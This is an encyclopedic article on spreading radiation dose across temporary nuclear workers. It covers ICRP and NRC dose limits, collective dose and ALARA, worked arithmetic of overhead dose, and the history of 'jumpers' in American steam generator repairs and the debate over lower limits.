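# Spreading radiation dose across temporary workers to stay within individual limits

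## Dose limits, collective dose and what spreading does to the total

Spreading means dividing the radiation dose of a job among more workers so that each stays below a legal limit. Operators of nuclear plants and accident cleanups use it when a task is too radioactive for an ordinary crew. Radiation rules generally cap each worker's dose but not the total across all workers, so a plant with enough people can lawfully do a highly radioactive job.

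If ten workers share a total dose of 600 millisieverts (mSv, the usual unit of dose) equally while repairing something inside a reactor building, each receives 60 mSv, which is more than an American worker may normally receive in a year. With thirty workers, each would receive 20 mSv and the job would be legal. This comparison comes from *Instruction Concerning Risks from Occupational Radiation Exposure*, a training guide issued in 1981 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator of civilian nuclear power. The NRC staff concluded that adding workers reduces the risk to each worker but not to the group as a whole, because the NRC assumes that the number of cancers depends on the total dose, however many people share it. Adding workers often increases the group's risk, since each extra worker also receives some dose while entering, finding the spot and leaving.

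### Dose and its units

Ionising radiation harms the body by depositing energy in it. The basic physical quantity is the absorbed dose, the energy deposited per kilogram of tissue, and its unit is the gray (one joule per kilogram). Absorbed dose alone is a poor guide to harm, because some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others and because some organs contribute more than others to the overall risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body founded in 1928 whose recommendations underlie most national rules, therefore uses two sets of weights. The definitions are in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, a page on the ICRP's own reference site. Multiplying the absorbed dose in an organ by a weight for the type of radiation gives the equivalent dose of that organ, H_T. Effective dose, E, is then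 a weighted sum over the organs:

E = Σ w_T · H_T

The tissue weights w_T add up to 1, so a dose to one part of the body can be expressed on the same scale as a dose to the whole body. A given dose to a hand alone has much less effect than the same dose to the whole body, partly because a hand contains little bone marrow.

The unit of effective dose is the sievert (Sv), and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of that. American documents mostly use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. According to the NRC guide, a whole-body dose of 4,500 mSv within an hour would kill about half of untreated adults within 60 days. By comparison, American workers who had a measurable dose in 1977 averaged about 6.5 mSv for the year, and fewer than 1 percent of the workers in the NRC's records exceeded 50 mSv.

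### What an individual limit is for

In *Publication 103*, adopted in 2007, the ICRP recommends that a worker receive no more than 20 mSv a year averaged over a defined five-year period, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The limit over the five years is therefore 100 mSv. A worker may receive 50 mSv in one year if the doses in the other four add up to no more than 50 mSv. Japan applies a limit of this form at Fukushima Daiichi.

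The American limit is simpler and looser. *Occupational dose limits for adults*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), sets it at 5 rem, or 50 mSv, a year, with no five-year average. A worker who received the full limit every year would reach 250 mSv in five years, two and a half times what the ICRP advises. The same regulation requires employers to subtract any dose a worker has already received that year with other employers, so transient workers, whom contractors send from one nuclear site to another for short jobs, do not get a new 50 mSv allowance at each site.

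Individual dose limits address two kinds of harm. Very high doses kill or disable so many cells that tissue fails. This direct damage appears only above a threshold dose, so a limit well below the threshold prevents it. Radiation also raises the risk of cancer, and the ICRP assumes that even the smallest dose raises it slightly, so a limit can only restrict how much of that risk one person bears. When the NRC last overhauled its limits, in 1991, it aimed for a level at which a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation, as it recalled in a July 2026 rule proposal.

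A dose limit does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones. In 1981 the NRC staff compared it to a highway speed limit, since a driver still runs some risk under the limit and may well arrive unhurt after exceeding it.

Fairness between workers also matters. Most methods for choosing the best protection weigh benefits and harms across everyone, and the ICRP has warned since 1990 that they can leave one person with far more exposure than the average. To address this, the ICRP recommends a "dose constraint", a cap below the legal limit that planners set in advance on the dose any person may get from a particular source.

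Spreading the dose can protect individual workers from injury. A plant that cared only about the total dose would send in its most skilled worker, once, for the whole job, because one person makes only one trip in and out. For a job that involves 3,000 mSv of exposure, this would be monstrous, since around 1,000 mSv within a few hours is enough to cause observable injury. The individual limit forces the plant to share the work out, but it doesn't specify when to stop adding people and start reducing the radiation.

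### Collective dose and the duty to go below the limit

Collective dose is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed by a job, plant or industry. A hundred workers who receive 20 mSv each have a collective dose of 2,000 person-mSv, which equals 2 person-sieverts, or 200 person-rem in American units. Spreading that dose over two hundred workers would halve each worker's dose and leave the collective dose unchanged, if nobody received any extra dose in the process.

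Neither the ICRP's recommended limits nor the American ones cap collective dose, but a separate duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) does affect it. The ICRP calls this duty optimisation, and says the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses should all be as low as is reasonable given economic and social factors. Tripling a crew therefore counts against a plan because it exposes more people, even when nobody comes near the limit. The ICRP adds that the best option is not necessarily the one with the lowest dose, since protection also takes money and effort.

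Dose limits set the maximum, and ALARA requires doses to be kept as low as practical below it (McDermott, 2026). The ALARA duty is still in force in the United States, but the NRC has proposed dropping it, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 December 2026 as the date for a final rule.

In a 1981 guide, the NRC staff said that spreading a worker's dose over a whole calendar quarter, instead of letting it reach the quarterly limit then in force in the first week, is not ALARA. They added that spreading a dose over more people does not reduce the overall risk either. A plant follows ALARA only when it reduces both individual and collective doses, by shortening the work or lowering the radiation levels around it.

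The NRC staff also considered a limit on the collective dose itself, using 100 person-rem a year per licensee as an illustration. They agreed that such a cap would force real reductions, whereas a plant can meet individual limits simply by using extra workers. They rejected it because they saw no workable way to choose the number. A power reactor could reasonably run to several hundred person-rem a year and a small industrial radiography firm to only a few. Even among radiography firms, the 1977 totals ranged from under 1 person-rem to 401, with an average of 9. A separate cap for each licensee would have to anticipate the next year's maintenance, which varies a lot and is generally unpredictable. These practical objections are fairly good, but without a cap, plants can still comply without reducing the collective dose.

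### The arithmetic of sharing a job

How much the total grows depends on a few quantities. Let W be the productive dose of a job, meaning the dose that comes with the actual work, summed over everybody who does it. Let L be the most that each worker may take on this job. And let o be the overhead dose, which a worker receives before and after productive work. A worker with an allowance of L has only L − o left to spend on the work itself, so the job needs

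N = W / (L − o)

workers, rounded up to a whole number. Each of them brings in one helping of overhead, and the collective dose is

C = W + N·o

Suppose that a job has W = 3,000 person-mSv and that every worker loses 1 mSv to overhead. The results for four different allowances are:

| Allowance per worker (L) | Workers needed (N) | Collective dose (C) | Overhead as share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | 62 | 3,062 person-mSv | 2% |
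| 20 mSv | 158 | 3,158 person-mSv | 5% |
| 5 mSv | 750 | 3,750 person-mSv | 20% |
| 2 mSv | 3,000 | 6,000 person-mSv | 50% |

Lowering the individual allowance from 50 to 20 mSv requires 96 more people and raises the collective dose by 96 person-mSv, about 3 percent. Lowering it from 5 to 2 mSv adds 2,250 person-mSv, and half of the collective dose then comes from walking in, looking around and walking out. At 1 mSv the job would be impossible, because each worker would use up the whole allowance before doing any work.

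Leaving the rounding aside, one can put the first formula into the second and get

C = W · L / (L − o)

The percentage increase therefore depends only on the ratio of overhead to allowance. If the work site is deep inside a contaminated building and overhead is 4 mSv, a plant with an allowance of 20 mSv needs 188 workers, and the total comes to 3,752 person-mSv. That is almost the same total as with an allowance of 5 mSv and an overhead of 1 mSv. A low limit thus adds little to the collective dose where access is easy, but much more where it is difficult.

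The formulas assume that the work can be divided into pieces of any size, that every worker has the same overhead, and that W is fixed. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because a plant that suddenly needs 750 people instead of 62 will not find 750 experienced ones. Newcomers take longer over the same weld or bolt and are exposed to radiation throughout. If a job takes them k times as long, the productive dose becomes k·W, and the number of workers and the collective dose both rise by the same factor. With k = 1.5 (an assumed figure) and an allowance of 5 mSv, the example job needs 1,125 workers and results in a collective dose of 5,625 person-mSv, compared with 3,158 person-mSv for a skilled crew with an allowance of 20 mSv. Newcomers may also need longer to find the right spot, which raises o.

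If the plant instead halves the radiation levels, say with shielding or by cleaning the surfaces first, productive dose and overhead both fall by half, to 1,500 person-mSv and 0.5 mSv per worker. At an allowance of 20 mSv, the job then takes 77 workers and about 1,540 person-mSv, so everybody's interests align. Workers also receive some dose while putting up shielding, and a planner has to add it to the total.

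### Harm under three dose-response curves

Whether a larger collective dose means more harm depends on how risk rises with dose, and there are several candidate shapes for that curve.

Regulators have mostly used the linear no-threshold model, in which each worker's added cancer risk is a constant times that worker's dose. The expected number of added cancers in the group is therefore the same constant times the sum of the doses, however that sum is divided among the workers. A thousand people with 1 mSv each have the same total expected harm as fifty people with 20 mSv each. If spreading raises the collective dose by a fifth, expected harm also rises by a fifth.

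If radiation adds no risk below some threshold dose T, a plant can remove the harm by spreading the work so that every worker stays under T. The dose that spreading adds to the collective total is then harmless, however large that total is.

A quadratic curve lies in between. Risk grows with the square of the dose, so halving a worker's dose cuts that worker's risk to a quarter. If N workers each receive L, the expected harm is proportional to N·L², which is the collective dose multiplied by the individual dose. Spreading raises the collective dose and lowers the individual dose. Expected harm falls until the allowance is twice the overhead, and spreading beyond that point increases harm even on this curve.

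For the linear case, the table applies the ICRP's overall fatal cancer risk of about 5 percent per sievert to the example job. This is equivalent to one expected death for every 20 person-sieverts. For illustration, the threshold column uses zero risk up to 10 mSv and the same 5 percent per sievert for any dose above that. The quadratic column gives values relative to the 20 mSv plan.

| Allowance per worker | Expected deaths, linear | Expected deaths, threshold at 10 mSv | Harm, quadratic (20 mSv plan = 1) |
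|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | 0.15 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| 20 mSv | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 5 mSv | 0.19 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 mSv | 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 |

On the linear model, each worker's added risk of a fatal cancer falls from about 1 in 1,000 at 20 mSv to 1 in 10,000 at 2 mSv, while the expected number of deaths nearly doubles. Any worker considering only their own dose would prefer the second plan. The ICRP's cancer figure for adult workers is slightly lower, at 4.1 percent per sievert after adjusting for severity. Using it would lower the figures in the linear column by nearly a fifth without changing the order of the plans.

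The figures in the threshold and quadratic columns apply to workers who receive no further dose. If risk depends on accumulated dose, a worker who takes 5 mSv at each of ten plants has accumulated 50 mSv, and the apparent benefit of the small shares disappears. The linear result is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how the dose is divided among workers.

In 1981 the NRC staff wrote that most scientists favoured either the linear model or a linear-quadratic mixture. At small enough doses the squared term hardly matters, so the mixture behaves almost like the linear model. Some scientists believed there was a threshold. A few held that the curve flattens out at higher doses, so that even very small doses carry a significant risk, which would make spreading worse than the linear model implies. Studies could not measure the effect accurately below about 1,000 mSv, because the exposed groups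 were small and the normal rate of cancer varies by place and year.

In 2007 the ICRP still assumed that risk is proportional to dose below about 100 mSv, and called this a prudent basis for managing risk. It acknowledged a 2005 report from the French Academies that argued for a practical threshold, but doubted that anyone would find conclusive evidence either way. Studies of nuclear workers have also become part of that debate. The 5 percent figure also depends on the ICRP's judgement that the solid-cancer risk inferred from high doses, such as those of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, should be halved for low doses. For a planner who does not know which dose-response curve is correct, reducing the radiation at the source is the safer choice, because lower doses for the same crew cannot increase the harm under any of the curves, while spreading the dose across more workers could reduce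 or increase it depending on the curve.

### Why the ICRP warns against counting deaths

Despite this uncertainty, the ICRP regards collective dose as a key quantity for comparing ways of protecting workers. It advises against using collective dose to forecast how many people will die, and it objects most strongly to forecasts that add up trivial doses across very large populations.

Five thousand workers who each receive 20 mSv have a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts, and so do ten million people who each receive 0.01 mSv. Multiplying by 5 percent per sievert gives five deaths in both cases, but the second estimate depends entirely on the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The two estimates look equally solid, and a reader who sees one quoted out of context cannot tell which it is. According to ICRPaedia, the ICRP has since repeated that a low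 dose may be measurable with reasonable accuracy, but the associated risk becomes increasingly uncertain as the dose gets smaller.

Comparing two shielding designs requires a less accurate risk coefficient than predicting the number of deaths does. If the true coefficient is 3 percent rather than 5, the predicted deaths for both designs fall by two fifths, and the better design is still better. Planners also work with the difference between the options, so any exposure common to both cancels out.

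The ICRP still says that anyone reporting a collective dose should state the range of individual doses and the period covered. Where individual doses differ by several powers of ten, the analyst should split the group into bands and treat each separately. If the collective dose is smaller than the reciprocal of the risk coefficient, which at 5 percent per sievert is 20 person-sieverts, the analyst should note that the most likely number of extra cases is zero. Every version of the example job is well below this threshold, with at most 6 person-sieverts. Using the NRC guide's figure that roughly a quarter of adults develop cancer, one would expect about 750 cases from other causes among the 3,000 workers of the 2 mSv plan. The linear model adds 0.3 deaths, which would be undetectable against that background.

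Comparing two degrees of spreading is harder than comparing two shielding designs, though. Individual doses differ tenfold between the 20 mSv plan and the 2 mSv plan, so an error in the shape of the assumed dose-response curve does not cancel out when the plans are compared. If there were a threshold at 10 mSv, the 2 mSv plan would be the harmless one, even though its collective dose is almost twice as high. The ICRP therefore asks planners to consider how the dose is distributed among individuals as well as the total.

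## Short-term workers in American reactor repairs in the 1970s and 1980s

American nuclear plants began spreading dose on a large scale in the early 1970s, often to repair steam generators. Christy (1984) reported in *Nuclear Janitors Risk Health and Safety* that contractors recruited thousands of people, known in the industry as "jumpers" or "glow-boys", for work that might last only minutes. A jumper typically practised one task on a mock-up, crawled into the steam generator to do that task, and left. Anyone who had used up their dose allowance by then could do no more radiation work until the next quarter.

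### Why steam generators gave such high doses

In a pressurised-water reactor, the steam generator transfers heat from the water that cools the core to a separate supply of water that drives the turbine. *Radiological Assessment of Steam Generator Removal and Replacement* (Hoenes, Mueller and McCormack, 1980) describes a typical steam generator as a steel vessel 21 metres tall, weighing about 310 tonnes and containing some 3,400 U-shaped tubes. Hot reactor water enters one half of the channel head, a domed chamber at the bottom of the vessel. It flows up through the tubes and back down, then leaves through the other half of the chamber.

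The tube walls are 1.3 mm thick, and at many plants they corroded early. A leaking tube lets radioactive water into the steam side, so plants had to inspect the tubes regularly and plug the bad ones or line them with a smaller tube called a sleeve. The open ends of the tubes are in the ceiling of the channel head. To work on them by hand, a worker had to climb in through a manway 41 cm across.

The chamber remained unsafe after the reactor shut down. Reactor water carries traces of corroded metal through the core, where neutrons make them radioactive, and then deposits them as a film on pipes and tubes. Two isotopes of cobalt account for most of the resulting radiation. At one reactor, cobalt-60 produced 26 percent of the radiation field after the first fuel cycle and 70 percent after the third. Cobalt-60 takes more than five years to lose half its activity, so waiting a few months before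 a repair helped less as a plant aged.

Hoenes and colleagues drew on measurements from several reactors that had run for three to six years. The dose rate was about 200 mSv an hour around the manway and up to 370 mSv an hour in the lower head. It was only about 12 mSv an hour on the work platform outside, so nearly all of a jumper's dose came from the few minutes inside.

### How the limits set the length of an entry

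Before the NRC overhauled its limits in 1991, they applied to each calendar quarter. The basic limit was 12.5 mSv (1.25 rem). A plant could go up to 30 mSv (3 rem) if it had obtained the worker's dose history and if the worker's lifetime dose stayed within

5(N − 18) rem

where N is the worker's age in years. This allows an average of 5 rem, or 50 mSv, for every year since the age of 18. A 25-year-old could have a lifetime total of up to 350 mSv. If that person had never done radiation work before, a plant could lawfully give them 30 mSv in every quarter, or 120 mSv a year, for four years before the formula got in the way.

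Dividing the quarterly limit by the dose rate gives the longest possible entry:

| Dose rate in the channel head | Time to reach 12.5 mSv | Time to reach 30 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv an hour | 7.5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 200 mSv an hour | 3.8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 370 mSv an hour | 2 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Real entries had to be shorter than these times, which include no allowance for error or for dose received on the way in. A worker who waited ten minutes on the platform would receive 2 mSv.

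A plant had a strong reason to get the dose history. The job from the previous section has a productive dose of 3,000 person-mSv. If 2 mSv of each worker's dose is overhead, the job needs 286 people at 12.5 mSv each, and the collective dose is 3,572 person-mSv. At 30 mSv each, it needs 108 people and the collective dose is 3,216 person-mSv. The higher limit slightly lowered the collective dose but more than doubled each worker's dose. It also made people with no earlier dose particularly useful, because they had their whole lifetime allowance left.

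Because the limit applied to each calendar quarter, a worker could receive 30 mSv on the last day of March and another 30 mSv on the first day of April. Mary Melville of Clark University in Massachusetts recommended a "sliding quarter" instead, which would presumably count any three consecutive months. She also wanted lower limits for temporary workers. Meinhold wrote a hostile review of her 1981 monograph, under the same title, *The Temporary Worker in the Nuclear Power Industry*, and answered that Melville never made a strong case for either change. The calendar rule did leave this gap, but that does not show how often plants used it.

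### Surry and San Onofre

In 1979, Surry Unit 2 in Virginia became the world's first pressurised-water reactor to have its steam generators replaced. The owner expected the new generators to reduce workers' dose in the long run, because tubes would need inspecting and plugging less often. Workers received a collective dose of 2,141 person-rem during the replacement, according to Hinson, in *Exposure Control During High Maintenance Jobs*, a 1991 NRC paper. That was over four times the average for a pressurised-water reactor in all of 1979. Among American reactors of this type, only Indian Point 1, in New York State, had recorded a higher dose, in 1973.

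More than 1,000 workers reported to Surry on the first day, more than the individual limits alone required. Over four quarters, about 180 people could lawfully have received the entire dose at 120 mSv each, or about 430 at 50 mSv each. A large construction job needs many trades, but Hoenes and colleagues attributed the numbers mainly to double crews. The utility had hired second crews in case one crew could not finish a task, and these people spent most of their time inside the containment building.

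This work involved overhead dose on a large scale. Everyone had to pass through security, badging and a whole-body count, which could leave part of a crew waiting for the rest, sometimes in a radiation zone. There were also fifty or more observers. Workers put up tents to contain radioactive dust, and sometimes received more dose from building a tent than from the cutting inside it.

Surry Unit 1 was repaired next, starting in 1980, with many of the same workers and supervisors. Virginia Electric and Power Company's *Steam Generator Repair Program for the Surry Power Station Unit No. 1* compared the two jobs at the same milestone. Unit 2 had taken about 1,050 person-rem to get there and Unit 1 took 792, about a quarter less. Installing lead shielding took 143 person-rem at Unit 2, while at Unit 1 it had taken 57 by the end of 1980, with most of that task finished. The utility attributed the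 reductions to the earlier experience and the use of specialists.

The two Surry figures for the shielding suggest that k, the newcomer factor in the earlier formulas, was about 2.5, although the first crew also had to work out the method during the job. The difference was smaller for the project as a whole, since workers on Unit 1 still received 1,759 person-rem. Some of that overall reduction came from better equipment and procedures.

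Jumping into the channel head was a larger part of the work at San Onofre 1 in California, where workers sleeved damaged tubes in 1980 and 1981. Hinson reports that the repair took nearly 3,500 person-rem, about six times the initial estimate. New and untested equipment broke down, but most of the dose came from honing the tubes and fitting the sleeves. At 3 rem per person per quarter, the job used up the equivalent of at least 1,160 full quarterly allowances. The work could continue despite the low estimate as long as the contractor could find more people.

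Melville's monograph also has a chapter on West Valley, a plant in New York State that had reprocessed used reactor fuel, so the debate about temporary workers extended beyond power stations.

### How many short-term workers there were

The best-known figures on the growth of temporary work at American nuclear plants come from Clark University. According to Christy, the number of temporary workers rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to 23,000 in 1976, and their share of the collective dose rose from 24 to 47 percent.

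Meinhold, who headed safety and environmental protection at Brookhaven National Laboratory, objected that Melville's count rested on an unpublished method. Melville's number of temporary workers for 1976 was 18 times the NRC's number of "transient workers", but the two terms covered different people. Brooks, in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1983*, an annual NRC report, counted workers as quarterly transients only if they had started and finished jobs at two or more licensed plants within one quarter. This excluded a jumper who did one entry at one plant and went home. There were 1,257 quarterly transients in 1976.

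The NRC later counted those people too. Its figures for 1982, which are slightly incomplete because clerks had not yet entered all the records, are as follows:

| Group, as the NRC defined it | Workers | Collective dose | Average dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly transients (two or more plants within a quarter) | 1,922 | 771 person-rem | 4.0 mSv |
| Yearly transients (two or more plants within the year) | 4,481 | 4,954 person-rem | 11.1 mSv |
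| Temporary workers (one plant, started and finished within the year) | 40,264 | 13,723 person-rem | 3.4 mSv |

The yearly transients include the quarterly ones. Brooks gives 29,090 temporary workers for 1977, the first year in that series, of whom 19,094 had a measurable dose, so Melville's 23,000 for 1976 looks about right. Her 47 percent for 1976 is harder to confirm. Temporary workers and yearly transients together received between a third and two fifths of the industry's collective dose in each year from 1978 to 1982, which is lower than her figure but still a large share.

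Most temporary workers received far less than 30 mSv in a quarter. In 1982, about 16,000 of them had no measurable dose, and the rest averaged 5.7 mSv. Some jumpers did use up a whole allowance in five minutes, but they were not typical of short-term workers. Workers who moved between plants received more. Yearly transients with a measurable dose averaged 12.4 mSv, nearly twice the workforce average. Those who had worked for four or more licensees averaged 22.4 mSv in 1977 and 14.7 mSv in 1982.

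Millar and Alvarez (1981) argued in *Analysis of NRC Data on Nuclear Power Plant Worker Exposures to Radiation*, a critique from the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, that the number of exposed workers rose because plants were spreading the dose. By their count, an average plant exposed 145 workers in 1969 and 1,010 in 1979, and they described this as "using up" workers. The collective dose per reactor rose from 178 to 593 person-rem over the same period. Because the number of workers per plant grew sevenfold while the dose grew a little more than threefold, the average individual dose fell.

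Spreading the dose would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it happened, because plants were also getting bigger and large repairs bring in many people who receive small doses. Special maintenance, which covers such repairs, accounted for 19 percent of the collective dose in 1975 and around 40 percent a few years later. By 1983, contractors' employees received 63 percent of the collective dose, and their maintenance workers alone received half of it. Critics had a stronger case with channel-head work, where dose clearly determined how long one person could stay.

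### Recruitment and what the workers were told

Jumpers worked for contractors such as Atlantic Nuclear Services in Virginia, which had hired an estimated 23,000 of them since 1974, or for reactor manufacturers that also did repairs. Melvin Miller, a spokesman for the Virginia firm, told Christy that its recruits ranged from college professors to bartenders and came for the good pay, which might cover a holiday or help someone through a gap between jobs. Some were union construction workers who had no building work at the time. Christy, however, wrote that most jumpers had few skills and poor prospects elsewhere, and that those who crawled into steam generators were mostly men in their mid-twenties without union representation, health insurance or job security.

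Atlantic Nuclear Services showed its recruits a film that compared the risk from radiation with the risks of eating charcoal-broiled steaks, smoking cigarettes or taking a trip on the freeway. Peter Lathrop, a factory worker who became a jumper, recalled videotapes saying that exposure below the NRC's limits was safe. He knew he was taking a risk but thought it acceptable because he would not do it again.

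This reasoning is sensible for one person, and the NRC's estimates gave it some support. Using a 1980 report from the National Academy of Sciences, Brooks put the added risk of a fatal cancer at about 1 in 10,000 for the average dose of 6.6 mSv in 1983. The same report implies a risk of between 3 and 6 in 10,000 for a jumper who received 30 mSv. The ICRP's later figure of 5 percent per sievert gives 15 in 10,000. These risks are small beside the one-in-six chance of dying of cancer that Brooks quotes for Americans in general. But telling people they were safe below the limit contradicted the assumption behind the limit, which is that any dose carries some risk.

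Even a careful employer would have struggled to explain all this to someone hired for a few days. Hoenes and colleagues noted that many workers at Surry may never have been in a radiation zone before. Radiation training sometimes came straight after another course, when people were too tired to take more in. The standard course was also meant for normal operation and might not cover the problems of a major repair.

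The unions disagreed about the NRC's limits. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which represented about three quarters of organised utility workers, supported them. One of its officials, Paul Shoop, said that jumpers were hard to organise because small contractors hired them once or twice a year at scattered sites, and that the union lacked a national contract strong enough to stop utilities from contracting the work out. Jerry Archuleta of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers Union questioned both the limits and the training. He said that nobody knew the effects of low doses, so companies had no basis for comparing them with a steak or a couple of cigarettes.

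Contractors argued that adults chose the work, were well paid and stayed within the law. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that contractors mistreated any individual jumper, at least where the jumper understood the risk. It doesn't address the Environmental Protection Agency's criticism that the industry was distributing the dose more widely instead of lowering the total.

### Records that arrived too late

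The individual limits worked only if a plant knew what dose a new arrival had already received elsewhere. Christy wrote in 1984 that jumpers alone were responsible for reporting their past exposure. A jumper who needed the next job had a reason to underreport it.

Since 1969, the NRC and its predecessor had required power plants to report on every monitored worker who left. Clerks coded these reports by hand and entered them into the NRC's central file, on a computer system at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By the end of 1983, the file held about 1,040,000 records on some 280,000 people who had worked at power plants.

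The records were useful for studying past exposures but not for checking a worker's earlier dose on arrival at a plant. Plants reported a worker's dose only after the worker had left, and clerks still had not entered all the 1982 records when Brooks finished the 1983 report in October 1984. Some plants also gave the monitoring period instead of the actual dates of exposure, and some lumped several periods together, so nobody could tell how much of the dose fell in each quarter. Companies with more than one plant sometimes reported the same dose twice.

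Brooks still found few clear violations. On average, fewer than two workers a year exceeded 30 mSv in a quarter by moving between plants, and in some cases the first plant had raised its dose figure after the worker left. A very few others may have escaped notice because of the lumped records. In 1983, all seven reported overexposures at power reactors came from dose-tracking errors. Five involved contract workers at Surry who received between 16 and 24 mSv before the plant had completed their history forms, so the 12.5 mSv limit still applied.

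The records show more about doses within the legal limits. Each plant reported only the dose a worker had received there, so a person who worked at three plants appeared as three people with smaller doses. Yearly transients appeared 2.6 times on average, and some worked at as many as nine plants in a year. The plants' reports listed 74 workers with more than 50 mSv in 1982, but the NRC found 125 when it added up each person's doses.

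A dose register that plants could consult before hiring would have closed much of this gap at little cost. In 1982 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, concluded that a computer system to do this would cost about $150,000 and that as few as five utilities could run it. That was about $2,000 for each of the country's 75 commercial reactors. The Forum added that the data could help researchers study the long-term effects of low doses. But when it surveyed the utilities, Christy reports, too few were willing to take part for the system to be useful, and 13 refused to commit any money. European rules later required individual dose records for outside workers.

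### No limit on the total

Even a perfect dose register would have helped enforce only the limits on individuals. Millar and Alvarez pointed out that neither the NRC nor any other agency regulated the workforce's total dose, although federal limits applied to the radiation that a plant released into its surroundings.

The ALARA duty was supposed to fill this gap, but the NRC had not said how much utilities must spend to avoid a given dose and did not ask them to report what they spent. Millar and Alvarez reported that utilities relied on "common-sense" judgements about what worked. Plant managers said their main concern was whether they could keep the plant running.

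Robert Alexander, who headed the NRC's occupational radiation protection branch, wrote in the preface to Brooks's report that his staff used the dose data to monitor the "potential transient-worker problem", to look for methods that reduced individual doses but might increase the collective dose, and to consider whether limits on collective dose were needed. The NRC never adopted such a limit. There were other ways to reduce the collective dose, such as robots that could work in the channel head. An environmental group had also petitioned the NRC to lower the individual limits.

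In 1981, Millar and Alvarez thought a shortage of skilled craftspeople might be the most compelling limit on the total. A nuclear welder who had reached the quarterly limit was hard to replace. The shortage mattered much less for simple tasks in the channel head, which a contractor could teach to a new recruit on a mock-up.

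## The American dispute over lower limits and how the total dose fell

In 1975 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency to cut the dose that any one worker could receive. The studies that followed considered annual limits as low as 5 mSv. Industry and regulators replied that a lower limit would force plants to bring in more workers, each of whom would receive some overhead dose, so the collective dose would rise.

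This reply relied on the critics' own linear model, under which a rule that raises the total dose causes more cancers even if it protects the most exposed workers. The critics still had a case about individual risk, and some later figures support it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Impact of Reduced Dose Limits on NRC Licensed Activities* (1994) put the added risk of a fatal cancer or severe genetic effect at about 1 in 10,000 for a year at the average worker's dose of 2.3 mSv. For a year at 50 mSv, the risk was 25 in 10,000, comparable to a year's risk in the more dangerous parts of mining, construction and agriculture. Brookhaven added that this higher risk might be unacceptable if it continued over much of a working life.

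### What the reply assumed

The reply holds if the amount of work and the radiation levels are fixed and every extra worker brings some overhead dose. Industry studies assumed fixed work and radiation levels. In 1978, Warman and colleagues at the engineering company Stone and Webster took the doses of reactor workers in 1976 and assigned everything above a new limit to additional workers. They assumed that dose rates would stay the same and that everyone would be productive 90 percent of the time. They concluded that a 20 mSv limit would sharply increase both the workforce and the collective dose, and that a lower limit would increase both even more.

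The Atomic Industrial Forum, the trade association that later estimated the cost of a dose register, analyzed the work task by task in the same year and reached a similar conclusion. Its main concern was finding enough workers. It assumed that plants would make no significant design improvements and would keep operating in much the same way. The Department of Energy surveyed its own sites in 1979 and largely agreed, but it paid more attention to modifying plants and removing radioactive material. It recommended more effort on ALARA instead of a lower limit.

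The NRC's records allow a rough check on the size of the effect. *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 1995* (Thomas and Hagemeyer, 1997) lists how many reactor workers fell into each dose band every year. The midpoint of each band can be used to estimate the total dose above 20 mSv per person, which a 20 mSv limit would have forced plants to shift to additional workers. The table uses Warman and colleagues' assumption that a tenth of the additional workers' dose goes to overhead. The last two columns show how much the industry's collective dose would have risen.

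| Year | Dose above 20 mSv per person | Share of collective dose | Increase if newcomers work equally fast | Increase if they take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 8,500 person-rem | 15% | 2% | 18% |
| 1989 | 1,450 person-rem | 4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1995 | 480 person-rem | 2% | 0.2% | 3% |

Plants would probably have kept workers below about 15 mSv to leave a margin, which would raise all these figures. The reply was right that a lower limit would have increased the total dose, and possibly right that the increase would have been substantial in the early 1980s. Most of that increase would have come from inexperience, and overhead alone would have added little. By 1989, so few workers were above 20 mSv that a lower limit could not have raised the total dose nearly as much.

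### Why a tighter limit can pay for shielding

The reply's weak point is its assumption that radiation levels stay the same. Even with slow newcomers in 1983, cutting radiation levels by about 16 percent would have cancelled the whole increase. A tighter limit also gives plants a reason to make such cuts.

When a plant runs out of allowances, it can hire somebody else or remove some of the exposure. If a worker costs w a year and has an allowance of L, of which o goes on overhead, hiring costs

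w / (L − o)

per unit of productive dose. This is the most that a plant should pay to avoid a unit of dose, if it considers nothing but its wage bill. The amount rises as L falls. Brookhaven used a cost of $53,000 a year and an internal limit of 40 mSv, ignored overhead, and got $13,250 per person-rem. With an internal limit of 15 mSv, the same calculation gives about $35,000.

Many ways of reducing the dose cost far less than either figure. Brookhaven National Laboratory took the examples below, among others, from a 1985 compilation by two of its researchers, Baum and Matthews. The savings are estimated over each measure's useful life, typically 30 years.

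| Measure | Cost in 1984 dollars | Dose saved | Cost per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing plugged steam generator tubes to inspect them | $5,000 | 1,600 person-rem | $3 |
| Mock-up training for steam generator work | $60,000 | 2,900 person-rem | $21 |
| Portable shielding for the channel heads | $50,000 | 1,490 person-rem | $34 |
| Low-cobalt tubing, if the plant is replacing its steam generators anyway | $198,000 | 3,500 person-rem | $57 |
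| A robot to inspect and repair tubes | $450,000 | 2,300 person-rem | $196 |
| Decontaminating the channel heads | $2,145,000 | 3,700 person-rem | $580 |

Adding up the savings would overstate the total, because a robot saves less in a channel head that the plant has already cleaned. But all six measures were worth buying even at an internal limit of 40 mSv, if the alternative was another full-time worker.

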